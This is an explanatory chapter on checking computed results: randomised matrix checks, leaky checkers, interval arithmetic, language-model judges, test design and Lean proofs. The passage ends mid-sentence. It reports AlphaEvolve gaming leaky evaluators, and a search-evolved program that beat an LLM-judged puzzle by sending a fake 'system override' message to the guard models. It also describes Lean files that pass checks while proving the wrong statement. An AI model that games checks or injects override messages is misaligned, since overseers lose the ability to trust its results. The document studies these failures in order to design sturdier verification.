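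Freivalds' test uses randomness to check a matrix product without rerunning the program. Suppose a program claims that AB = C for n × n matrices A, B and C. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The test instead picks a column r of random 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If the claim is true, the two always agree. If it is false, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is that entry times rⱼ, plus terms that don't depend on rⱼ. At most one of the two values of rⱼ can make this sum zero, so the test misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

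For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a table C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), which reveals the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses it. Two of the four possible columns r reveal the error.

The notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525*, a course on randomised algorithms, recommend repeating the test k times, which lowers the probability of missing an error to at most 2⁻ᵏ. The running time grows with kn². Twenty trials bring the probability below one in a million. Unlike repeating a self-check that reuses faulty code, repetition helps here because each trial uses fresh random numbers.

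*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) gives timings for multiplying matrices of size 2,048 by 2,048. A remote server took 0.65 seconds, and the user took 0.01 seconds to check the result. With a generic protocol, which proves that the server carried out a given computation, the server took 18.23 seconds and the user took 2.89 seconds. The generic proof is also weaker evidence that the result is right, because it shows only that the server ran the program as written. Checking the product itself also catches errors caused by bugs in the program.

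### How a checker leaks

Some requirements cover infinitely many cases, and a checker may replace them with a finite sample. Suppose a problem demands a function that is positive everywhere from 0 to 1, and the checker evaluates it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = (x − 0.55)² − 0.001

passes. Its lowest sampled values, at 0.5 and 0.6, are both 0.0015. But f(0.55) = −0.001, and f is negative from about 0.52 to 0.58. Halving the step to 0.05 catches this function but not (x − 0.525)² − 0.0005, which dips below zero between 0.5 and 0.55. Every fixed grid has such functions.

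A search that earns a higher score for a lower function will tend to end up in the gap, where an honest mistake would rarely fall. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluation. One source was *leaky* verifiers that replaced global constraints such as positivity with discrete versions.

Their clearest example concerns triangles in networks. A network with a large share of all possible links must also contain some share of all possible triangles. The problem is to find the smallest share of triangles for every share of links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But the true curve of minimum values bulges upwards in places, and a straight line across a bulge runs through combinations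 that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spread its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the true minimum. All 100 networks were genuine, but the evaluator wrongly assumed that networks could also exist at every point on the lines between them.

The corrected evaluator credited each network only with the bounds that follow from it. If a network has link share p and triangle share t, the minimum triangle share is at most t at any smaller link share and at most t + 3(q − p) at any larger link share q. So the evaluator drew a flat line to the left of each network's point (p, t) and a line with slope 3 to its right, and scored the area below all of these lines. That area can never be smaller than the area under the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

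In another problem, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically and AlphaEvolve could suggest any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one, for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to step functions with a fixed step size.

They could recognise both failures because the scores were better than known results allow. On an open problem, a leak that slightly improved the record would look like a discovery.

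### Exact and interval arithmetic

*Interval arithmetic* covers the points between grid points by evaluating a function on a whole range at once. Each quantity becomes a pair of limits, and each operation returns limits that contain every possible result. For x from 0.5 to 0.6, x − 0.55 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, its square lies between 0 and 0.0025, and f(x) lies between −0.001 and 0.0015. These limits include negative values, so the checker cannot pass f. An exact evaluation at 0.55 then shows that f fails. For (x − 0.55)² + 0.001, the same steps give limits of 0.001 and 0.0035, which prove that the function is positive for every x from 0.5 to 0.6.

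The limits always contain the function's true values but can be too wide. Multiplying out the last function gives x² − 1.1x + 0.3035. On the same range, interval arithmetic treats x² and 1.1x as if they varied independently and returns limits of −0.1065 and 0.1135. The checker must then split the range into smaller pieces or report "not checked". It should not report a failure, because the function is positive.

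Rounding causes errors even at a single point. Python, like most languages, stores decimals in binary with limited precision, so it evaluates `0.1 + 0.2 <= 0.3` as false, a false rejection, and `0.7 + 0.1 < 0.8` as true, a false pass. Exact fractions avoid both errors. Interval arithmetic rounds lower limits down and upper limits up so that the interval still contains the true value.

Exact checking is slower, so on one problem Georgiev and colleagues explored the trade-off between a fast verifier that used ordinary decimals and could accept invalid answers, and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. A search could use the fast verifier to rank candidates and the slow one for the final check. Another problem asks for points spread over a sphere so that certain averages come out exactly right. There, they accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. They state that this gives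 only a high-precision candidate, and they leave a computer-assisted proof that an exact solution lies nearby to future work.

A report can also give both the proven figure and the estimate. For a three-dimensional version of the puzzle about moving a sofa round a corner, Georgiev and colleagues report a rigorous lower bound of 1.81 on the volume and an estimate of 1.84.

Circle packing shows why a small tolerance matters. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Escher-Loop* (2026) states that every circle must lie inside the square and that the centres of any two circles must be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. There are 325 pairs to test. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that research groups test these requirements differently. The checker in the open-source system OpenEvolve allows an error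 of 10⁻⁶, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap.

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, one can enlarge every radius in any valid packing by half that amount and still pass. This adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii without improving the arrangement. Competing results can differ by less than that. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reached about 2.635983 with the tolerant checker and 2.635978 in a separate run with the exact one, a difference of about 0.000006.

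The tolerant result did not depend on the slack, however. Reducing every radius by 10⁻⁸ made the packing pass the exact checker and lowered the sum of the radii by only 0.00000026. Where it works, a good general method is to search with a tolerance, repair the answer, and then run an exact check on the repaired version. The exact check is easy for circles because comparing the squared distance between centres with the square of the summed radii avoids square roots.

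A solver's instructions can also include the tolerance in place of the exact requirement. In a related task with 21 circles, *SpecEvo* (2026) instructed its solver to keep centres at least the sum of the radii apart "minus the tolerance, as the validator requires". A solver that follows this advice is working on the checker's version of the problem, in which circles may overlap slightly.

### Requirements in ordinary language

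Many tasks include requirements that no formula captures, such as a positive tone. The usual checker for these is another language model, which can also be exploited. Georgiev and colleagues tried a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played three guards, some of whom had to lie, and AlphaEvolve wrote the questions. A logically perfect strategy earned $83 on average instead of the possible $110, because the guards got complicated questions wrong. The search eventually reached $110 with a program that no longer solved the puzzle and instead sent the guard a message announcing a fake system override and ordering it to tell the truth.

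A safer design gives the language model only the requirements that need it. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, do this with a system called NSVIF. Take the instruction "Write a positive review of 80 to 100 words that mentions the price or the opening hours." NSVIF would handle it in these steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a formula that combines them, such as L ∧ T ∧ (P ∨ H) for length, tone, price and hours, where ∨ means "or".
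2. It classifies each as a *logic constraint*, which code can test, or a *semantic constraint*, which depends on meaning. Length is a logic constraint and tone a semantic one.
3. It writes a Python test for each logic constraint and a short prompt for each semantic one. If the Python code keeps crashing, a prompt replaces it.
4. A solver combines the results according to the formula, and the system reports which constraints failed and why.

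To test the system, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, a set of 820 writing instructions, each paired with an output. Of these outputs, 391 obey the instruction and 429 do not. Every instruction contains both kinds of constraint. The table compares five ways of checking, all using GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Wrong outputs it passed | Right outputs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt that asks for a verdict | 347 (80.9%) | 2 (0.5%) |
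| One prompt with optimised wording and step-by-step reasoning | 41 (9.6%) | 173 (44.2%) |
| Several roles that debate the verdict | 117 (27.3%) | 60 (15.3%) |
| NSVIF with prompts for all constraints | 81 (18.9%) | 49 (12.5%) |
| NSVIF | 23 (5.4%) | 18 (4.6%) |

A pass from the single prompt multiplies the odds that an output is right by only about 1.2, compared with about 18 for a pass from NSVIF. The last two rows show how much the code adds. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words in a text, while a line of Python counts them.

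All 23 false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the output when it called the checker. The altered text obeyed the instruction, so the tests correctly passed it. A program that reads the answer directly from the file or message would avoid this. Of the 18 false rejections, 12 came from wrong verdicts on semantic constraints, and one came from a constraint that was not in the instruction.

The method depends on a capable model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, listed all the constraints correctly for 734 of the 820 instructions but misclassified at least one constraint in 508 instructions. It then wrote code to check questions of meaning, for example by testing whether a text on education contained the word "education". With this model, NSVIF rejected about three-quarters of the correct outputs. Su and colleagues rate it below the single prompt on a score that combines precision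 and recall, although NSVIF gave slightly more correct verdicts overall (60.4% against 54.1%).

A separate verdict on each requirement also makes an answer easier to repair. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When the feedback identified the broken constraint, the model produced an output that passed NSVIF in fewer than five rounds for all nine. When the feedback indicated only that something was wrong, the model still failed on three of them after 15 rounds. Nine cases is a small sample, and, as with self-tests, the revised outputs may still contain errors that the checker misses.

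VIFBench's only semantic constraints are topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because people disagree about them least. They left out qualities such as clarity and fluency. For requirements like those, the report should name the judge along with the verdict, because another reader could reasonably disagree.

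## Designing tests when the answer is itself a program

Often the answer a user wants is a program, and the condition then applies to every input the program may receive. Suppose the twelve-divisor problem has a variable limit, so the program must take any positive whole number x and print the largest number below x that has twelve divisors and lies directly between two primes, or print nothing if there is no such number. A checker can confirm that the output for x = 100 is right, but that covers only one input. A proof can cover all of them, but few programs come with one. The usual compromise is to test the program on a sample of inputs and compare each output with the expected one.

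### How easily random tests miss a fault

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent test has a 1% chance of exposing a fault, 100 tests have a 37% chance of missing it, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes 459 tests, and rarer faults take more.

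| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance that 100 random tests all pass | Tests needed to bring that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 1% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 46,050 |

Passing 100 tests is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem, because a program that fails on 3% of inputs still has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

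The formula also assumes that the tests come from the same range of inputs as the program's real use. One of the faulty programs from earlier scans upwards and stops at the first hit, so it prints 60 for every limit above 60. This is correct for limits from 61 to 72 but wrong from 73 on, when 72 is also below the limit. The program fails on 928 of the limits from 1 to 1,000, so a single test drawn from that range will probably expose the fault. It fails on only three of the limits from 1 to 75, and ten tests drawn from that range miss the fault about two-thirds of the time.

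Other faults rarely show up even over the wider range. The faulty `range(1, x - 1)` from earlier changes the result only when the answer is the number just below the limit. Between 1 and 1,000 this happens at eight limits: 61, 73, 109, 151, 199, 229, 349 and 523. A hundred random tests miss the fault 45% of the time, but one test at 73 always catches it.

Designed tests also catch more faults than random inputs do on real programs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had five coding agents write tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. They ran these tests on 26,682 submissions that the site had rejected. With at most 50 inputs per problem, the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of the faulty submissions, while the same number of random inputs caught 82.7%. AtCoder's own tests caught 93.6% when the researchers reran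 them. These figures exclude programs that failed only by running too slowly.

### Five ways to find better tests

The table below shows what four faulty programs print at five limits. A cross marks a wrong output.

| Program | x = 65 | x = 73 | x = 91 | x = 100 | x = 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 108 |
| Does not test y − 1 | 60 | 72 | 72 | 96 ✗ | 108 |
| Tests primes only by dividing by 2, 3 and 5 | 60 | 72 | 90 ✗ | 90 ✗ | 108 |
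| Stops at the first hit, scanning up | 60 | 60 ✗ | 60 ✗ | 60 ✗ | 60 ✗ |
| Skips the number just below the limit | 60 | 60 ✗ | 72 | 72 | 72 ✗ |

*Boundary cases* are inputs at the edge of a requirement. Because the answer must be below the limit, the limits 72 and 73 are worth testing together. At 72 the right answer is 60, and a program that wrongly allows y = x prints 72. At 73 the right answer is 72, and a program that stops one number short prints 60. The smallest inputs are also worth testing, since no number qualifies until the limit reaches 61.

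Another method is to build an input that breaks a particular wrong solution. For example, a limit of 91 breaks the program with the shortcut for primes, which then prints 90. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) introduces a system that looks for such inputs, and it broke two programs that had full marks on the official tests. One of them, written for a problem from the American programming olympiad USACO, solved the problem but then ran a needless loop whose length was the square of the size of each group of identical cows. The system put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time.

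In early 2025, models were poor at finding inputs that make a wrong program fail. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs from Codeforces contests. The model is given the problem and the wrong program, and must write code that prints an input on which the program fails. The best models at the time succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by their ratings, they could solve nearly half of the problems themselves. Giving OpenAI's o3-mini a correct solution as well raised its result only to 9.3%. The researchers deliberately chose programs that were hard to break. They preferred ones that had passed the organisers' tests until another contestant broke them, and removed 58 of 403 candidates because random inputs exposed the fault within a minute.

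Newer agents are much better at finding such faults, even without seeing the faulty program. In the study by Xie and colleagues, five agents wrote tests after seeing only the problem and one correct solution. Tests by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed faults in 589 of the 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, or 2.9%. The five agents' tests together exposed 906. But Codex's tests missed 1,136 programs that AtCoder's tests had rejected, so neither set could replace the other.

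A tester can also check properties that must hold for every input, which avoids working out each expected output. The output for the twelve-divisor problem must have twelve divisors and two prime neighbours, whatever the limit. Checking this catches the programs that print 96 and 90. Raising the limit from x to x + 1 adds only one candidate, x itself, so the answer must either stay the same or become x. The program that skips a number breaks this rule, because its output changes from 60 to 72 when the limit goes from 73 to 74. But the program that always prints 60 satisfies both properties, so properties alone are not enough here.

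Comparing the program with a slow *reference program* also catches that fault. The reference can try every number below the limit and count divisors one at a time, because it has to be correct but not fast. For small limits, a tester can compare the two programs on every input from 1 to 1,000. Faults that appear only on large inputs need other tests, because the reference would take too long.

The fifth method, *mutation testing*, measures the tests themselves. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many of the altered programs the tests catch. If the four faulty programs above are used as the altered programs, tests at 65 and 70 catch none, while tests at 73 and 100 catch all four. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) notes that some changes have no effect on what a program does. For example, starting the search at 2 instead of 1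 never changes the answer, because 1 has only one divisor. No test can catch such a change, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so a score below 100% does not always mean that tests are missing.

Planted faults are useful only if they resemble real ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that the standard changes made by two popular tools covered only ten of 23 listed kinds of programming error, so it had language models write the faults instead.

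### Choosing tests with a matrix

Large collections of tests contain many that catch the same faults. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, use linear algebra to find out how many different patterns of failure there are. They write the results as a matrix with one row for each wrong program and one column for each test, where 1 means that the program fails the test. For the four faulty programs, the matrix is:

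| Program | 65 | 73 | 91 | 100 | 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test y − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut for primes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stops at the first hit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skips a number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of rows such that none is a linear combination of the others. Here the third row is the sum of the second and fourth, and the other three rows are independent, so the rank is 3. Counting columns instead of rows always gives the same number. The columns for 73, 91 and 100 are independent, the column for 65 is all zeros, and the column for 109 repeats the one for 73. Any program in the collection that passes the tests for 73, 91 and 100 therefore passes all five.

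The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch every program in the matrix. In this example, 73 and 100 catch all four programs. Adding 91 also distinguishes the shortcut for primes from the missing test of y − 1, which would help identify what was wrong.

Luo, Huang and colleagues used the same idea to choose wrong programs for a benchmark called TC-Bench. For each problem, they kept as many programs as the rank and tried to minimize the overlap between their failures. In the example, this would drop the program that stops at the first hit, because it shares failures with all the others. They ended up with 9,347 wrong programs for 877 contest problems, less than 2% of the submissions they started with.

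The researchers tried five methods of generating tests with 13 language models, and the best combination caught only about 60% of these programs. The figure would have been higher for a random sample of wrong programs, because the researchers had removed duplicates and programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests. The matrix also covers only the wrong programs collected and the tests written so far, so a program with a new kind of fault can still pass every chosen test.

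### Where the expected output comes from

Most tests need an expected output as well as an input, and if that output is wrong, the test rejects correct programs. In contests, the organisers' solutions can serve as references, and Sinha, Goel and colleagues used them for REFUTE.

Many other researchers rely on agreement between several human solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked a language model only for programs that generate test inputs. They ran up to ten human solutions on each set of 15 inputs and kept the set only if at least two solutions agreed on every output. The model never had to work out an answer, so its mistakes could produce a useless or invalid input but not a wrong expected output.

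Accepted solutions can agree on an output that is still wrong. Xie and colleagues took the expected output from eight accepted solutions, and at one stage their tests had exposed 729 apparently faulty programs. When they compared the outputs of 80 accepted solutions, the majority matched the supposedly faulty program in 125 cases, 123 of them on a single problem. They withdrew these cases and another 15 caused by rounding, which left 589. They then had a language model write new solutions without access to the expected outputs, and these solutions produced the expected output in every remaining case where a program had given a wrong answer.

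Each test input must also meet the task's precondition, since failing on any other input does not make a program wrong. Xie and colleagues used a separate program for each problem to check that inputs obeyed the stated rules. Across the five agents, this check removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem did not allow.

If a task has several correct outputs, a test that compares answers with a single stored output will reject the other correct ones, so the test needs a checker like those in the previous section. REFUTE, the AtCoder study and several other benchmarks leave such tasks out. The error rates they report may therefore be too low for ordinary software, where such tasks are common.

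Sometimes no reference exists. A user who has just received a program from a language model may have only the description of what it should do. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, propose a method for this situation, called TRAILS:

1. A language model reads the description and lists different situations the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each situation, and the method runs the program on them.
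3. The model sees the description, one input and the program's output, but not the code, and judges whether the output is right.
4. The method accepts the program if the model approves at least a set share of the outputs, such as 80%.

Hiding the code avoids the problem seen earlier with tests written after faulty code. In one example, Alice should win a coin game against Bob. A model that read the faulty code traced it to the output "Bob" and called it correct. The same model noticed the contradiction when it saw only the rules, the input and the output.

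Tambon and Papadakis tested three mid-sized open models on two collections of contest programs. They measured how well the verdicts correlated with the truth, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In all six comparisons, TRAILS with the 80% threshold beat a model that read the code. It scored 0.51 to 0.66 on the easier collection, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the model that read the code, and 0.25 to 0.43 on the harder one, compared with 0.19 to 0.33. The correlations are modest, and the researchers chose the threshold because it worked best on the same data. The method also used 12 to 22 times as much text.

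One weakness of TRAILS is that it discards any input that causes a crash, because a crash can mean either a faulty program or an invalid input and the method can't distinguish the two. One program in the study crashed whenever x was larger than y and worked otherwise. TRAILS discarded every input that would have revealed the fault, and the model approved the rest.

### What more tests do to each kind of error

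A program passes a set of tests only if it passes every one, so adding a test can make a passing program fail but can't make a failing program pass. The added test may therefore reduce the number of incorrect programs that pass, but it may also increase the number of correct programs that are rejected. A valid test doesn't cause any false rejections because every correct program passes it, but a test with the wrong expected output can reject every correct program.

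Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the first effect in *OJBench*, where they evaluated models on 232 problems from Chinese and international contests, with an average of about 32 tests each. Adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, and every model's score fell as they added more. The researchers had confirmed that correct submissions passed the tests, so the drop probably came from wrong programs that a smaller set of tests would have accepted.

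Chambon and colleagues measured both effects. They randomly sampled 300 problems from an older collection, for which they had human solutions already labeled right or wrong, and generated new tests. They obtained usable tests for 257 problems and compared the results before and after adding them.

| Average over 257 problems | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions that pass | 8.27% | 2.11% |
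| Right solutions that pass | 99.99% | 89.98% |
| Problems where more than 5% of wrong solutions pass | 81 | 27 |

As the argument implies, the false-pass rate did not rise on any problem. On one problem it fell from 53% to 5%, and every correct solution still passed. On another it fell from 41% to 3%, but three-quarters of the solutions labeled correct now failed.

Among the 10% of "right" solutions that failed, some really were faulty, and the original tests had missed the fault. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions and failed three labeled right, but manual inspection confirmed that those three labels were wrong. Other failures were false rejections caused by inputs that were too large, broke an unstated rule, or had several valid outputs. These are the results before filtering. Chambon and colleagues then removed tests that too many right solutions failed, and dropped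 problems that still looked unreliable.

Even without filtering, the added tests made a pass stronger evidence that a solution is right. If the labels are correct, passing the original tests multiplies the odds of a right solution by about 12 (99.99 / 8.27), and passing the larger set multiplies them by about 43 (89.98 / 2.11).

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives models programs with planted faults to repair. To check how many of the repairs that passed its tests were wrong, the researchers submitted 216 of them to LeetCode, a programming site with a larger set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%, though with so few rejections the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.7%. This is lower than the 8.27% above, but the two rates measure different things, because 1.85% is the share of passing repairs that were wrong and 8.27% is the share of wrong solutions that passed.

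The rate is also low partly because a repair starts from a program that is nearly right, so there are fewer ways for it to go wrong. For programs that models wrote from scratch, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a rate of 6.5% on a benchmark with the same source of problems. In line with this, the four rejected repairs changed more of the original program than the accepted ones did.

### Runs in which no test executed

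Every program passes a test suite that contains no tests. A suite can be empty by accident, for example if a folder has the wrong name or a filter matches nothing. Many graders read only the *exit code*, a number a program returns when it ends, with 0 meaning success. Until version 3.12, Python's built-in test runner printed "OK" and returned 0 even if it had found no tests to run. After such a run, a model can read the output correctly and report "all tests pass" even though the run didn't test its program.

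A run can also end before any test starts, and a grader may then mistake the error for a failed test. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built software tasks automatically from real faults in public projects. It accepted a task if the exit codes showed that the tests failed before the official repair and passed after it. The exit codes agreed with a manual reading of all 2,085 test logs. But in about 8% of the accepted tasks, the tests had been unable to run before the repair, often because they called a function that the repair would add. A model that repairs the fault without creating a function of that name fails such a task.

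A careful grader counts the tests that ran and treats an error as a separate result. It can also list the required tests by name, so that a missing test counts against the program. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, accept a set of security tests only if both the vulnerable and the repaired versions of the software run without errors, and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one.

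### Tests that accept only one solution

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also give one of the most detailed counts of what goes wrong in tests. In each of their tasks, an agent must write a feature that once had a security hole in the original project. For 347 of these tasks, the project's developers had written security tests when they closed the hole. The researchers had a language model write a second set of tests, then ran both sets on 2,450 agent solutions that already worked as features.

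The two sets agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers treated the shared verdict as correct. A language model attacked each of the other 179 to test whether it was secure, and the researchers checked 33 of its rulings by hand and overturned two. One of the two sets was wrong about each of these 179 solutions, so there were 179 wrong verdicts in total.

| Wrong verdict | Developers' tests | Model-written tests |
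|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions rejected, out of 635 | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable solutions accepted, out of 1,815 | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |

The true error rates may be higher, because any mistake that both sets made is invisible in this comparison.

The developers' tests rejected far more good solutions, and 68 of their 106 false rejections happened because the test required some detail of the developers' own repair that security did not depend on. For example, markdownify, a tool that converts web pages to plain text, turns a level-3 heading into a line starting with three # marks. An attacker could write a heading of level 9,999,999 and make the program produce millions of # marks. The developers' repair treated every level above 6 as 6, and their test checked that a level-10 heading came out exactly like a level-6 heading. Four agent solutions treated a level-10 heading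 as ordinary text instead, which stops the attack just as well, but the test rejected all four. The model-written tests gave the program huge heading levels and checked that the output stayed short, and all four solutions passed.

Of the 30 false passes from the developers' tests, 23 came from tests that tried only one input or one route into the program, so a solution could block that attack and leave a similar one open. Of the 25 from the model-written tests, 14 came from checks that could not have detected the fault. For example, one kind of security hole depends on a program following a link to another address. A test that replaces the network connection with a stand-in that never follows links will pass whether or not the hole is there.

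These results suggest that tests should check the effect that matters, such as the length of the output, rather than how one programmer achieved it. The task description should also state any detail the tests require. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution, so an agent could have succeeded only by guessing or remembering the original repair.

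### From passing tests to an acceptable change

SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to popular Python projects, had the same problem. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The two faults probably reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the original repair, a model that remembers it passes while one that solves the problem differently may fail, so a higher score could reflect better memory rather than better programming.

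Better tests would fix the false rejections, but a project might still refuse a change that passes perfect tests. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex was told to change as little as possible when repairing programs with single-line faults. 76% of its repairs passed the tests, but only about 40% of its edits counted as necessary. It often rewrote code that already worked, which gives a reviewer more to read and creates new chances for error.

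The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, it grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, meaning accept them into the project. Needless edits and poor style can therefore count against a change, as well as faults. This standard also depends more on judgement, so two maintainers could disagree about a change even when they agree that it works. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

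## Machine-checked proofs and the statement they prove

A proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out, but proofs contain mistakes too, and long ones are hard for people to check. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs mechanically. Lean, the one AI companies mostly use for mathematics, can confirm that a statement in its formal language has a valid proof. It can't check whether the statement is the one the user intended, as its reference manual warns.

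### From the statement to the kernel

A Lean theorem consists of a name, a formal statement and a proof.

```lean
theorem small : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`. The proof, `rfl`, is that both sides compute to the same value. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that makes the final check on every proof, computes 4 on both sides and accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would reject the proof.

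In longer proofs, the user writes commands such as "simplify" or "try every case". Other parts of Lean expand these into a complete proof, in which each step applies one of a few fixed rules. The kernel then checks every step. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof or how, so a language model can supply it. The proof is a certificate in the sense used earlier.

Every proof rests on *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, but a file can add others, including false ones. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will still build the file, with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`.

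### A valid proof that the answer is 90

The Lean file below appears to prove that 90 solves the twelve-divisor problem, whose answer is 72.

```lean
def prime (n : Nat) : Bool :=
  n % 2 != 0 && n % 3 != 0 && n % 5 != 0

def divisors (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  ((List.range n).filter fun d => n % (d + 1) == 0).length

def good (y : Nat) : Bool :=
  divisors y == 12 && prime (y - 1) && prime (y + 1)

theorem answer :
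    good 90 ∧ ∀ z : Nat, z < 100 → good z → z ≤ 90 := by
  decide +kernel
```

The theorem states that 90 is good and that no good number below 100 is larger. The last line makes the kernel check every case. The theorem is true and its proof is valid, but `prime` here is the faulty shortcut from one of the earlier Python programs, which counts 91 as prime. With the usual definition, the proof would fail. A second kernel would also accept the file, since the proof contains no error, so only someone who reads the definition of `prime` will notice the problem.

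Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* collects six other misleading files, all of which build successfully. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one proves that 1 is prime.

| Trick in the file | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| It adds a false axiom | The list of axioms |
| It uses `sorry` | The warning and the list of axioms |
| It switches off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through a kernel again |
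| It uses a number system that contains only 0, so 2 + 2 and 5 are both 0 | Reading the statement |
| It redefines "+" to add an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| Its definition of a prime omits "at least 2" | Reading the definitions |

The last three passed every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel.

Honest authors also make such mistakes. The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because Lean accepts any well-formed statement, whether or not it is true. But no valid proof of it could compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. A formal statement that is true but weaker than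 the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. By the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the papers had a complete Lean proof four days after the release. They added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

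Lean code published with a paper doesn't always state the paper's main theorem. A Xena Project post reports that this is the case for about 38 (13%) of 290 theorems with Lean code. OpenAI had supplied the code to go with each paper and never said that it stated the main theorem. The post's author suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were complete.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, without restricting the kind of algebraic structure involved. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The post calls this an impressive achievement in itself. Lean confirmed a consequence of the paper's argument, but the conjecture itself still depended on the written proof. A reader who saw that the paper's Lean code compiled could easily conclude, wrongly, that Lean had confirmed the whole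 conjecture.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error invalidated the argument in one paper, and the other two relied on that paper's construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of error because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the step before. OpenAI's notes on the release had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

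The three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers without Lean code mostly reflect how quickly somebody noticed one sign error. Few people could have read many of the papers by then, so the very low withdrawal rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate.

### What Lean confirms about the written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof in Lean may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example. They asked ChatGPT to translate a proof that

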